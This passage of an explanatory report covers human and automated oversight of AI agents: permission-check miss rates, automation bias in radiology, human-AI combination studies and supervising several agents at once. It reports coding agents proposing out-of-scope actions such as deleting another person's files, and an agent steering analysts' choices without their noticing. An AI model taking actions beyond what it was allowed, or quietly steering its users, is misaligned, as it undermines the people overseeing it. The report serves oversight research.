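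The check's catch rate on the 1,053 planted commands means little without its rate of false alarms, because a check that blocked everything would have caught them all. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic wrote that the check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" where the stakes are high.

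Anthropic has strengthened the check since then. Apollo Research, a safety company that worked with Anthropic, tested the check on simulated attacks before and after the changes and found that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. But *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a different kind of problem, tasks with deliberately unclear limits, and found that auto mode missed most of the actions that went too far.

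*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the same tasks to examine why such checks fail. Under the original requests, the checks approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. These rates don't fairly rank the three products, because each check judged only its own agent's actions. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting another person's files, and the check approved the deletion.

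Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the user's request nor the output of the agent's tools. Yang and colleagues then stated the permitted scope in each request, for example by limiting the agent to the user's own files. On the same recorded actions, the checks' miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checks blocked fewer legitimate actions. Switching to a stronger model had not reliably helped. When the agents reran the tasks with the scope stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

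The person who made a request often knows a rule that the request left out. For example, a purchasing manager knows that the agent may cancel only the manager's own orders, and would recognise a colleague's order in an approval prompt. This gives a human reviewer an advantage over the automated check, but only if the reviewer reads the prompt. Writing the rule into the request takes one sentence and helps both the agent and the check.

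The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to approve every few steps does not keep them safe. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's announcement, Willison (2026) points out that auto mode still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation that it can resist attackers. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This limit works even when nobody is paying attention, though it also rules out some useful tasks.

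Automated checks are nonetheless becoming standard. Newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so the check handles most routine approvals instead of the user. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so they need to be able to do it well.

### Improving the prompts that remain

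Cutting the number of prompts saves time, but there is less evidence that it improves people's answers. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. The share of dangerous actions that got through fell from 57% when the reviewer received all 125 actions in the test to 42% when the reviewer received only the 64% that a model rated riskiest, even though some dangerous actions then never reached the reviewer. This benefit follows from the assumed fatigue, so the simulation shows how extra prompts could do harm but not whether real reviewers tire this quickly.

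In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts did not block more of the actions that went too far. For one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and left the other ten, including all seven of these, for people to decide. They blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group that saw every prompt. Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. This group saw 10.9 prompts on average and blocked only about 40% of the seven.

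The rules failed mainly because people chose "ask" for 114 of 140 of them and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Setting a rule may have reassured them that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test that explanation. Yan also added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. The simulated day was also short, so fewer prompts might still help people who have been answering them for hours.

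The case for asking only about irreversible actions is stronger, at least in theory. In Anthropic's sample of actions by other companies' agents, 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would send four prompts in 500 actions, and reading them would take 80 seconds instead of 2.8 hours. If the one dangerous action in 500 is irreversible, the user would have to spot it among four prompts instead of 500. These figures assume the software can recognise which actions are irreversible, and no experiment here measured whether people then catch more dangerous actions. Even in Yan's group that was asked to approve every action, 35% allowed the assistant to permanently delete an old work timesheet that the task had not asked it to delete.

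Plan review is popular, but researchers have mostly measured what people prefer. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred to confirm progress during a task rather than only at the end. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists plan review and warnings about irreversible actions among the alternatives to simple approve-or-reject prompts. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reviewing a plan gives the user a chance to notice that the agent has misunderstood the limits and to state them. A plan cannot reveal a mistake that the agent makes later, such as the extra zero in the box contract.

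Planted tests have the longest record, mostly from visual search. Many countries require airport scanners to project false images of weapons into travellers' bags and tell the screener afterwards that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested similar methods on 102 students who searched for a letter T among L shapes. The T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Fifty of the students also did 50 test trials scattered among the ordinary ones, each containing a T and followed by feedback. The other 52 did their 50 test trials with feedback in one block halfway through, and only half of those trials contained a T. Both methods helped students find more targets in the ordinary trials, with no rise in false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the tests worked by making targets seem more common, and that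 feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image. Becker and colleagues note that people still miss rare targets more often when forced to wait before they answer, so a countdown on the "allow" button may add delay without much protection.

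A company could plant one fake dangerous prompt for every 20 real prompts. If 1 real prompt in 500 is dangerous, employees would see 25 planted dangers for each real one, and 5% more prompts overall. The company would also learn how often employees catch the planted dangers. But these would have to resemble the dangers employees face in their work. In Becker and colleagues' second experiment, students looked for both a T and an O, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the tests. If the company plants only commands that delete files, employees may get better at noticing deletions but still approve a payment to the wrong supplier.

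## How well people correct AI advice and finished work

Someone who approves a bad action in a hurry may still catch the mistake later, when they can see the whole result and no agent is waiting for an answer. To correct an error then, a reviewer has to form an independent view of what the work should contain, notice where the result differs from it, judge which of the two is right, and act on that judgment. If the reviewer succeeds at each step 80% of the time, they correct only 41% of errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

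The steps fail for different reasons. A manager who reads the agent's draft contract first may never form a separate view. A manager who has a view may still overlook a missing delivery clause, because nothing on the page draws attention to it. If the manager remembers wanting 500 boxes but sees 5,000 in the draft, they may assume the agent found a bulk discount. Even a manager who is sure the draft is wrong may let it through because the supplier wants an answer today.

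### Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject correct output. Five radiology societies warn of both in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*.

The cost model for choosing what to delegate counted the errors that a reviewer catches but assumed that reviewers never add any. Suppose the AI is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer corrects a share d of its errors but spoils a share f of its right answers. Review then makes the work more accurate only if

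pd > (1 − p)f

In the contract example, p is 5% and d is 60%, so the manager corrects 3 contracts in every 100. A manager who also spoils more than 3 of the 95 good ones leaves the company with more faulty contracts than if nobody had read them. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, the manager can spoil only about 0.6% of the good drafts before review does net harm. Reviewers therefore have to be more careful about overruling the AI as it improves.

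### Whether people with AI beat either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and the two did together. People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

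That second comparison is demanding because it uses whichever of the two did better, which is known only after the results are in. A manager has to guess beforehand whether the agent or the buyer is better at comparing offers. When their scores are close, the higher one is also partly luck.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In over 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

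In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and reached 69% with the AI's help. This was 4 fewer correct answers in 100 than the AI gave alone, so people replaced more of its right answers with wrong ones than they corrected. People alone classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy, and reached 90% with the AI's help, which was 17 more correct answers in 100 than the AI gave alone.

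The type of task also mattered. Combinations did worse than the better of the human or AI alone in decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), and slightly better in creation tasks, such as writing a text (g = 0.19). The gain was small and rests on just 34 effect sizes, so it could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that in creation tasks, people can supply the idea while the AI fills in the routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two decisions.

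Most of the systems in those experiments were older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, using almost entirely different studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
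| Compared with the better of the two | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Giving explanations | No significant effect | Larger gains over people alone |
| Dividing the task into parts | No significant effect | Larger gains on both comparisons |

The overall pattern held, although only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in the newer analysis came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which lag behind the newest models. If models keep improving faster than the people who check their work, those people's changes will do more harm than good on more tasks, as they did with the hotel reviews.

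### Radiologists who count the same evidence twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, examined what goes wrong when professionals judge cases with an AI prediction in front of them. They had 227 radiologists read past patients' chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with the AI's estimated probability of each disease added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. Because most of these diseases have no definitive test, they scored each answer against the combined judgement of five experienced chest radiologists.

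By that standard the AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Seeing the predictions made them more accurate when the AI was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

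Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that together fit the data. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own assessment, although both were based partly on the same image.

A person can trust an AI too little and still be swayed by it too much in the same case. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 4 to 1. The radiologist should put the chance at 80%. The AI also reports 80%, but it has picked up the same shadow and adds no new evidence, so the radiologist's estimate shouldn't change. A radiologist who treats the prediction as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, and arrives at 94%. One who also treats it as fresh evidence but gives it only half the weight multiplies the odds by 2 (the square root of 4), to 8 to 1, and still arrives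 at 89%.

The double-counting can make the AI's advice harmful. Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight would not do so by itself. They conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, most patients should get their diagnosis either from the AI alone or from a radiologist who does not see its prediction. If radiologists combined the information correctly, many more patients would be better off with a radiologist who sees the prediction.

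Radiologists may accept more of an AI's findings as they gain experience with it. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system through more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lung. At first, they rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all. Each radiologist's monthly volume almost doubled, with no change in patient mortality. The fall in rejections could mean that the radiologists had learned when the AI was right or that they had stopped checking. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, and mortality is a crude measure of missed or wrongly diagnosed clots.

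### Experience and wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested radiologists with wrong suggestions that the researchers had planted. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with a suggested rating from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

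| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures compare radiologists' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so the gap includes any help from the right suggestions as well as the harm from the wrong ones. The product was also fictional, and few hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong on 12 of 40 mammograms.

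*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment on brain scans, in which experience offered more protection. Nine readers assessed 20 cases with and without AI. Where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings either way. The experiment had too few readers at each level to show how much experience helps. A false mark on a scan may also be easier to dismiss than a wrong overall rating, because the reader can check the marked spot.

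General training in AI does not remove the problem either. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore, led by Ihsan Qazi, in which all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI answers. Half of them then had access to AI advice with planted errors in three of six cases. They averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, compared with 84.9% for those whose advice was accurate throughout. Since everyone took the course, the trial does not show whether the course helped.

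### Hard for the person or hard for the AI

In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, AI predictions helped radiologists who were uncertain but harmed the performance of those who were confident. The predictions also made radiologists less accurate when the AI itself was uncertain. Advice therefore helps most on cases that are hard for the person and easy for the AI.

Reviewers can't always tell which cases those are, because people misjudge their own ability on hard cases, as Fügener and colleagues' image experiments showed.

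Skilled people have more to lose from poor advice. An article in The Transmitter describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without an older kind of computer aid. With the aid, the six most skilled readers found significantly fewer of the difficult cancers. They may have passed over areas the aid left unmarked.

This is a reason for the purchasing manager to vary the kind of review. Any buyer can check an agent's summary of a familiar supplier's terms, but a clause on foreign customs duties, which neither the buyer nor the agent handles well, needs someone who knows customs law.

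### Screening programmes that change who reads what

In the examples so far, the AI advises a person who then judges the whole case. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes two other uses in screening programmes where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The AI can replace one of the readers, or it can sort the mammograms by risk before anyone reads them. Sorting can bias radiologists, because those who know that a pile contains more cancers may unconsciously change how readily they flag a possible cancer.

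The largest test of sorting is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The AI sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

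Those interim results left open whether the single readings were missing cancers that would surface later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results on cancers diagnosed after a clear screening, either before the next one was due or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, but the true value could plausibly lie between 0.65 and 1.18. The trial ruled out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it did not establish that AI reduces the number of missed cancers.

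Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening finds, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Finding more cancers raises sensitivity even if some would never have caused illness. The European panel thinks the extra detections were mostly worthwhile, because most were small, invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

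MASAI succeeded where advice alone had failed in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but the workflow can't be given sole credit because the two studies used different AI systems and covered different diseases. Radiologists in MASAI also saw marks on the images that could have biased them. The trial still shows that a programme can move attention away from low-risk cases without losing accuracy overall. It did this by having the AI rank the cases, which did not depend on radiologists becoming better at judging the AI's advice.

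In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. If the AI's risk score exceeded a set threshold, the case went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Three readers did better than the usual two. This design guarantees an independent view, and the software detects disagreements, so people have to concentrate only on judging which reading is right.

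Human reviewers also influence each other. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* found that second readers in the British screening service agreed more often with a first reader who was more experienced than they were. It found no harm to the service's results. Still, a manager who asks a junior buyer to double-check a contract should probably not mention that the finance director has already approved it.

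### Experts who took the agent's side

A diagnosis has a right answer, at least in principle, but much of the work that people give to agents also involves choices with several reasonable answers, where a reviewer has no error to find. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) tested how much an agent influences such choices. Fifty professional analysts worked with Claude Code to estimate whether a fictional farming cooperative's advice programme for farmers had raised productivity, and then recommended whether the cooperative should expand or end it.

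Each analyst had to make four choices about method, which Turner (2026) lists in *AI advice and expert judgment*. For example, analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost, and could count each farm equally or weight farms by production. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, but the analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to argue honestly and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's German report on the experiment, *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026).

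The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Analysts who had taken a side before the agent gave its opinion were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed.

The agent also favoured one of the two final recommendations, but its effect there was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been chance. Even so, the coin flips that set the agent's preferences predicted 82% of the final recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. The agent's earlier choices can therefore largely determine a final decision that an analyst makes personally. The purchasing manager is in the same position if the agent has decided to compare suppliers on price per box and to leave out late deliveries.

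When the analysts explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may have been hiding its influence, they may not have noticed it, or they may have found the arguments convincing and adopted them as they might a colleague's. Older research on price estimates makes it plausible that they didn't notice. The Transmitter reports that estate agents who saw manipulated asking prices followed them as closely as students did, but largely denied it.

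The analysts did not necessarily make mistakes, since both options were defensible. Using the agent also seems to have improved the work in other respects. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 6% of the analyses done with it and 55% of those done without, according to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The danger arises when many analysts use one model with one set of preferences, because readers can mistake their agreement for evidence. Fifty analysts working alone would make different choices, and their disagreement would show readers how uncertain the answer is.

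The experiment was small, and Anthropic ran it on its own product. KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had begun. The analysts had no stake in the fictional cooperative, and might resist more if their reputations depended on the choice.

### Deciding first

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's should keep a person's view independent. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this to prevent anchoring, the pull of the first answer a person sees, and to leave a record that a company can examine later.

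Making a decision before seeing AI advice does not make people immune to it. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products. They then showed each participant either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation and let them revise. Of the participants, 81% made changes, almost all towards the advice, and by about half the suggested amount on average. In Herdagdelen and colleagues' experiment, some analysts switched sides even after taking one. In one version of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists always diagnosed without AI before diagnosing with it, and the researchers found no evidence that this order affected diagnostic quality.

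Deciding first also takes time. A manager who writes a whole contract before opening the agent's draft saves no time by delegating. But noting the supplier, quantity and maximum price takes only a minute, and having "500" written down would make an extra zero in the draft hard to miss. For choices of method, Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that the agent ask for the user's position first or give the best arguments for both sides, according to 凤凰网.

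### Explanations and stated confidence

The evidence on whether AI explanations help is mixed. They had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis, and in Choi and colleagues' study, a short rationale made no detectable difference to how far participants followed the advice. In the 2026 meta-analysis, people gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations, but the studies that used explanations may have differed in other ways.

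Explanations do seem to help when people can check them quickly. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible scams. Security analysts who used it reached verdicts 77% more accurate than a control group's. Bono, who works at Microsoft, credits both the agent's explanations and the order in which it presented the emails. When an explanation points to a suspicious link, the analyst can look straight at that link in the email.

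But an explanation that helps people accept good advice may not help them reject bad advice. In a 2023 experiment led by Sarah Jabbour, the accuracy of 457 US clinicians fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI. Showing them which parts of the X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy. To test an explanation fairly, researchers have to include cases where the AI is wrong.

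Stating the AI's confidence had no significant effect in the 2024 meta-analysis either. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment saw exact probabilities and still misused them. Confidence is more useful for deciding who should handle a case, as in Fügener and colleagues' first experiment, because people then don't have to interpret it.

### Tests and evidence supplied with the work

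An agent can also supply material for checking its work, such as test results, sources or calculations. But people may take the presence of this material as proof that the work is correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct once it passed its tests, and findings that people took citations in an AI's answer as a sign of accuracy.

One of the planted errors in the Lahore trial shows why a reviewer should check that the evidence an AI cites is in the file. The patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that worsened during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. The AI instead suggested ALS and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the file. A physician could have caught this just by looking for the test result, without knowing more about ALS than the AI did.

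Evidence is strongest when it comes from a source other than the agent. If the agent writes both the contract and a test that the contract matches the request, misreading the request can make both wrong. A short program that compares the quantity in the contract with the quantity in the manager's original order would catch the extra zero every time, even when the manager was tired. It would not detect that the agent had picked the wrong supplier, but the manager could use the time saved to check that.

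### Whether oversight rules make bad systems acceptable

Laws often require a person to review an AI system's decisions. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires that people overseeing high-risk systems can interpret, override and stop them, and that they stay alert to automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively.

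Green's larger objection is that such rules can do harm even when everyone follows them. Suppose a city wants software that flags benefit claims as fraudulent, and critics show that it often flags honest people. The city can answer that a caseworker reviews every flag. If the caseworkers approve nearly all of them, the review changes few decisions, but it makes the software politically acceptable and lets the city and the vendor blame the caseworkers for mistakes. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could review both before the system goes live.

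Review sometimes works. In the experiment with bird pictures, people raised the AI's accuracy from 73% to 90%. The other experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis in which people were better than the AI to begin with are also good evidence. MASAI and Microsoft's email trial are weaker evidence than they look, because both compared people using AI with people working without it. They show that AI can improve human work, but not that people catch the AI's mistakes. Green's first claim is therefore too broad if it covers every reviewer, but it fits the cases where the AI is better at the task, which are becoming more common.

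A second reply is that full automation may be unlawful or unacceptable, so the realistic alternative to a caseworker with AI is a caseworker without it. In both meta-analyses, people with AI did better on average than people without it. But we can infer little from that average about a system whose errors fall mainly on one group of people, and a caseworker who sees one claim at a time would struggle to notice such a pattern.

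The successful cases fit Green's proposal better than the rules it criticises, because researchers measured the results in each case. A company could do the same before making contract review compulsory. It could plant errors in drafts and count how many its buyers correct, as well as how many good clauses they spoil. If the buyers correct few of the planted errors, the company needs a different check or a different reviewer. Until it has one, it should not tell its finance director that a person reviews every contract.

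## Dividing one person's attention among several agents

A buyer who can review one draft contract properly may be unable to review five that arrive within the same half hour. More than a third of individual Codex users had overlapping tasks in the week Johnston and colleagues examined, and any of those tasks can pause for the user's input while the user is busy with another. Engineers who wanted one operator to run several robots faced this problem too, and they devised a way to estimate how many robots one person can handle.

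### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of agents or robots one person can supervise without leaving any idle. Estimating it requires measuring neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long a person then needs to get it working properly again.

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a purchasing agent works for 20 minutes on its own and then needs 5 minutes of the manager's attention. During those 20 minutes, the manager can give four other agents 5 minutes each and be free again when the first one stops. The fan-out is 20/5 + 1, or five agents.

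Fan-out varies a great deal with the task and the machine. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found in experiments with simulated robots that the benefit of adding robots tailed off at about eight, but they thought this number depended heavily on the task. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 in a search-and-rescue task, which is too low for one person to keep two robots busy, and 2.30 when the robot could make its own plans.

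With language-model agents, interaction time depends mostly on how much the person reads. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study of developers who run several coding agents, cites measurements showing that such agents write 34 to 47 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second. An average adult reads about 5.3. Reading everything therefore takes six to nine times as long as writing it, which puts the fan-out below 1.2. Agents also spend time running tests and loading pages, so the real fan-out is somewhat higher. Even so, anyone who keeps five agents busy leaves most of their text unread.

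Neglect time is harder to observe in an agent than in a robot. A robot stuck against a wall has visibly stopped making progress, but the agent that added a zero to the box contract kept working. By the formula's definition, its neglect time ended when it wrote the wrong quantity, hours before anyone looked. A manager who measures only the time between an agent's questions will overestimate how long it can safely work unwatched.

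### Waiting in line and going unnoticed

The simple formula also assumes that two agents never need the manager at once. They often will if 20 and 5 minutes are only averages and both times vary randomly, following the exponential distribution that queueing models usually assume.

| Agents | Share of time the manager is busy | Average wait for the manager | Requests handled per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
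| 1 | 20% | none | 2.4 |
| 4 | 69% | 4 minutes | 8.3 |
| 5 | 80% | 6 minutes | 9.6 |
| 8 | 97% | 16 minutes | 11.6 |
| 20 | 100% | 75 minutes | 12.0 |

With five agents, each request waits about six minutes, even though the manager is idle a fifth of the time. Being busy 80% of the time may already be too much. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the manager should run four agents.

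Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to the formula. They count both the time a vehicle waits while the operator deals with another and the time it needs help without the operator realising.

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If the manager's agents wait 5 minutes on average, the fan-out falls from five to three (20/10 + 1). If the manager also takes 10 minutes to notice that an agent needs help, the fan-out falls to two.

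To see how much waiting matters, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them in the military or training for it, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. Waiting in line averaged 35 seconds, while waiting because the operator had not noticed a problem accounted for 264 seconds. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The total also includes the time operators spent working out a solution while the drone waited. Accounting for the waits lowered the estimated fan-out in the harder session by 36% to 67%, depending on the software assisting the operator.

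One version of the software armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, which is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Even with this version, the estimate fell by 36%. Another version warned of busy periods ahead and suggested ways to avoid them. Its users struggled the most, because they became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and overlooked drones that needed immediate attention.

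Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The waiting times also come from people who had four drones each, and someone with two would probably overlook less. Cummings and Mitchell present their formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction. Still, operators lost far more time to problems they hadn't noticed than to queues. A manager in the same position would gain little from answering questions faster and more from a screen that shows which agents have stopped.

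### The cost of coming back to a task

Returning to an agent takes time even when its question is simple, because the manager has to remember what the agent was doing and what it has already tried. Cummings and Mitchell counted this time as part of interaction time but could not measure it separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood its situation again.

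Frequent small questions take up extra time because the manager has to reorient for each one. If reorienting takes 3 minutes, an agent that works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention takes up 8 minutes of the manager's time, and the fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5. If the agent instead stops every 10 minutes for 2.5 minutes of attention, the simple formula still gives 5, since both times have halved, but the fan-out with reorientation is only 2.8. An agent should therefore save up its small questions when it can keep working without the answers.

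All 14 developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed had experienced this problem. Most ran two to four sessions at once, most commonly three. One said that by the time they returned to the first window, they couldn't remember or find what they had told the agent there. The developers most consistently missed error messages and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response. Some found that agents had been waiting for answers without their realizing it.

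To cope with several agents, most of the developers divided the work so that no two agents changed the same files. Reconciling overlapping changes had taken one developer longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. Half kept written logs of what each agent had decided. Some picked one main session to follow closely and left the others at the edge of the screen.

Long and colleagues built a tool around these habits. It plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps the logs, and flags agents that are waiting for the user. They tested it on 16 people from their own company. Each person had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for another six without it. With the tool, participants finished 5.7 tasks instead of 4.2 and completed 63% more tasks per minute. The peak number of agents they ran at once rose from an average of 2.3 to 3.3. But they did not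 feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

Participants also did not have to review the code. They took about 3.7 minutes per task without the tool and 2.2 with it. If each task had needed another 5 minutes of review, the gain would have shrunk from 63% to about 20%. The tool made it easier to keep agents working, but the experiment did not show whether people using it would catch more of the agents' mistakes.

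People who run a single agent face some of the same difficulty. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of agents at a large technology company about waits lasting from 15 seconds to several minutes. The users could not predict how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, which was sometimes useful but mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven to their phones or social media, where some stayed longer than they intended.

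Pu and colleagues point out that a person who leaves a running agent for another task still has to keep an eye on it, because it may finish, stall or ask something at any moment. The fan-out formula treats all 20 minutes of neglect time as available for other agents, but someone who doesn't know whether the wait will last 20 minutes or two spends part of that time checking.

Pu and colleagues designed a side chat that let users ask about the running task and showed them decisions the agent had made without instructions. Sixteen people who tried it felt less distracted and noticed gaps in their own requests, but they also reported a higher mental workload, partly from interpreting the suggestions. Reading something useful during every wait also uses up attention, and one interviewee said that not every wait needs to be filled.

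### Search, work or ask

An agent can spare a person a question by finding the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models the choice between asking and searching for several agents that share one person. In its running example, a procurement manager has several agents, each handling one purchase. An agent may not know the longest acceptable delivery time, which might be in earlier orders or known only to the manager. Until it finds out, the agent can collect prices and calculate costs, which don't depend on the delivery limit.

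The model divides time into periods, and each one goes as follows:

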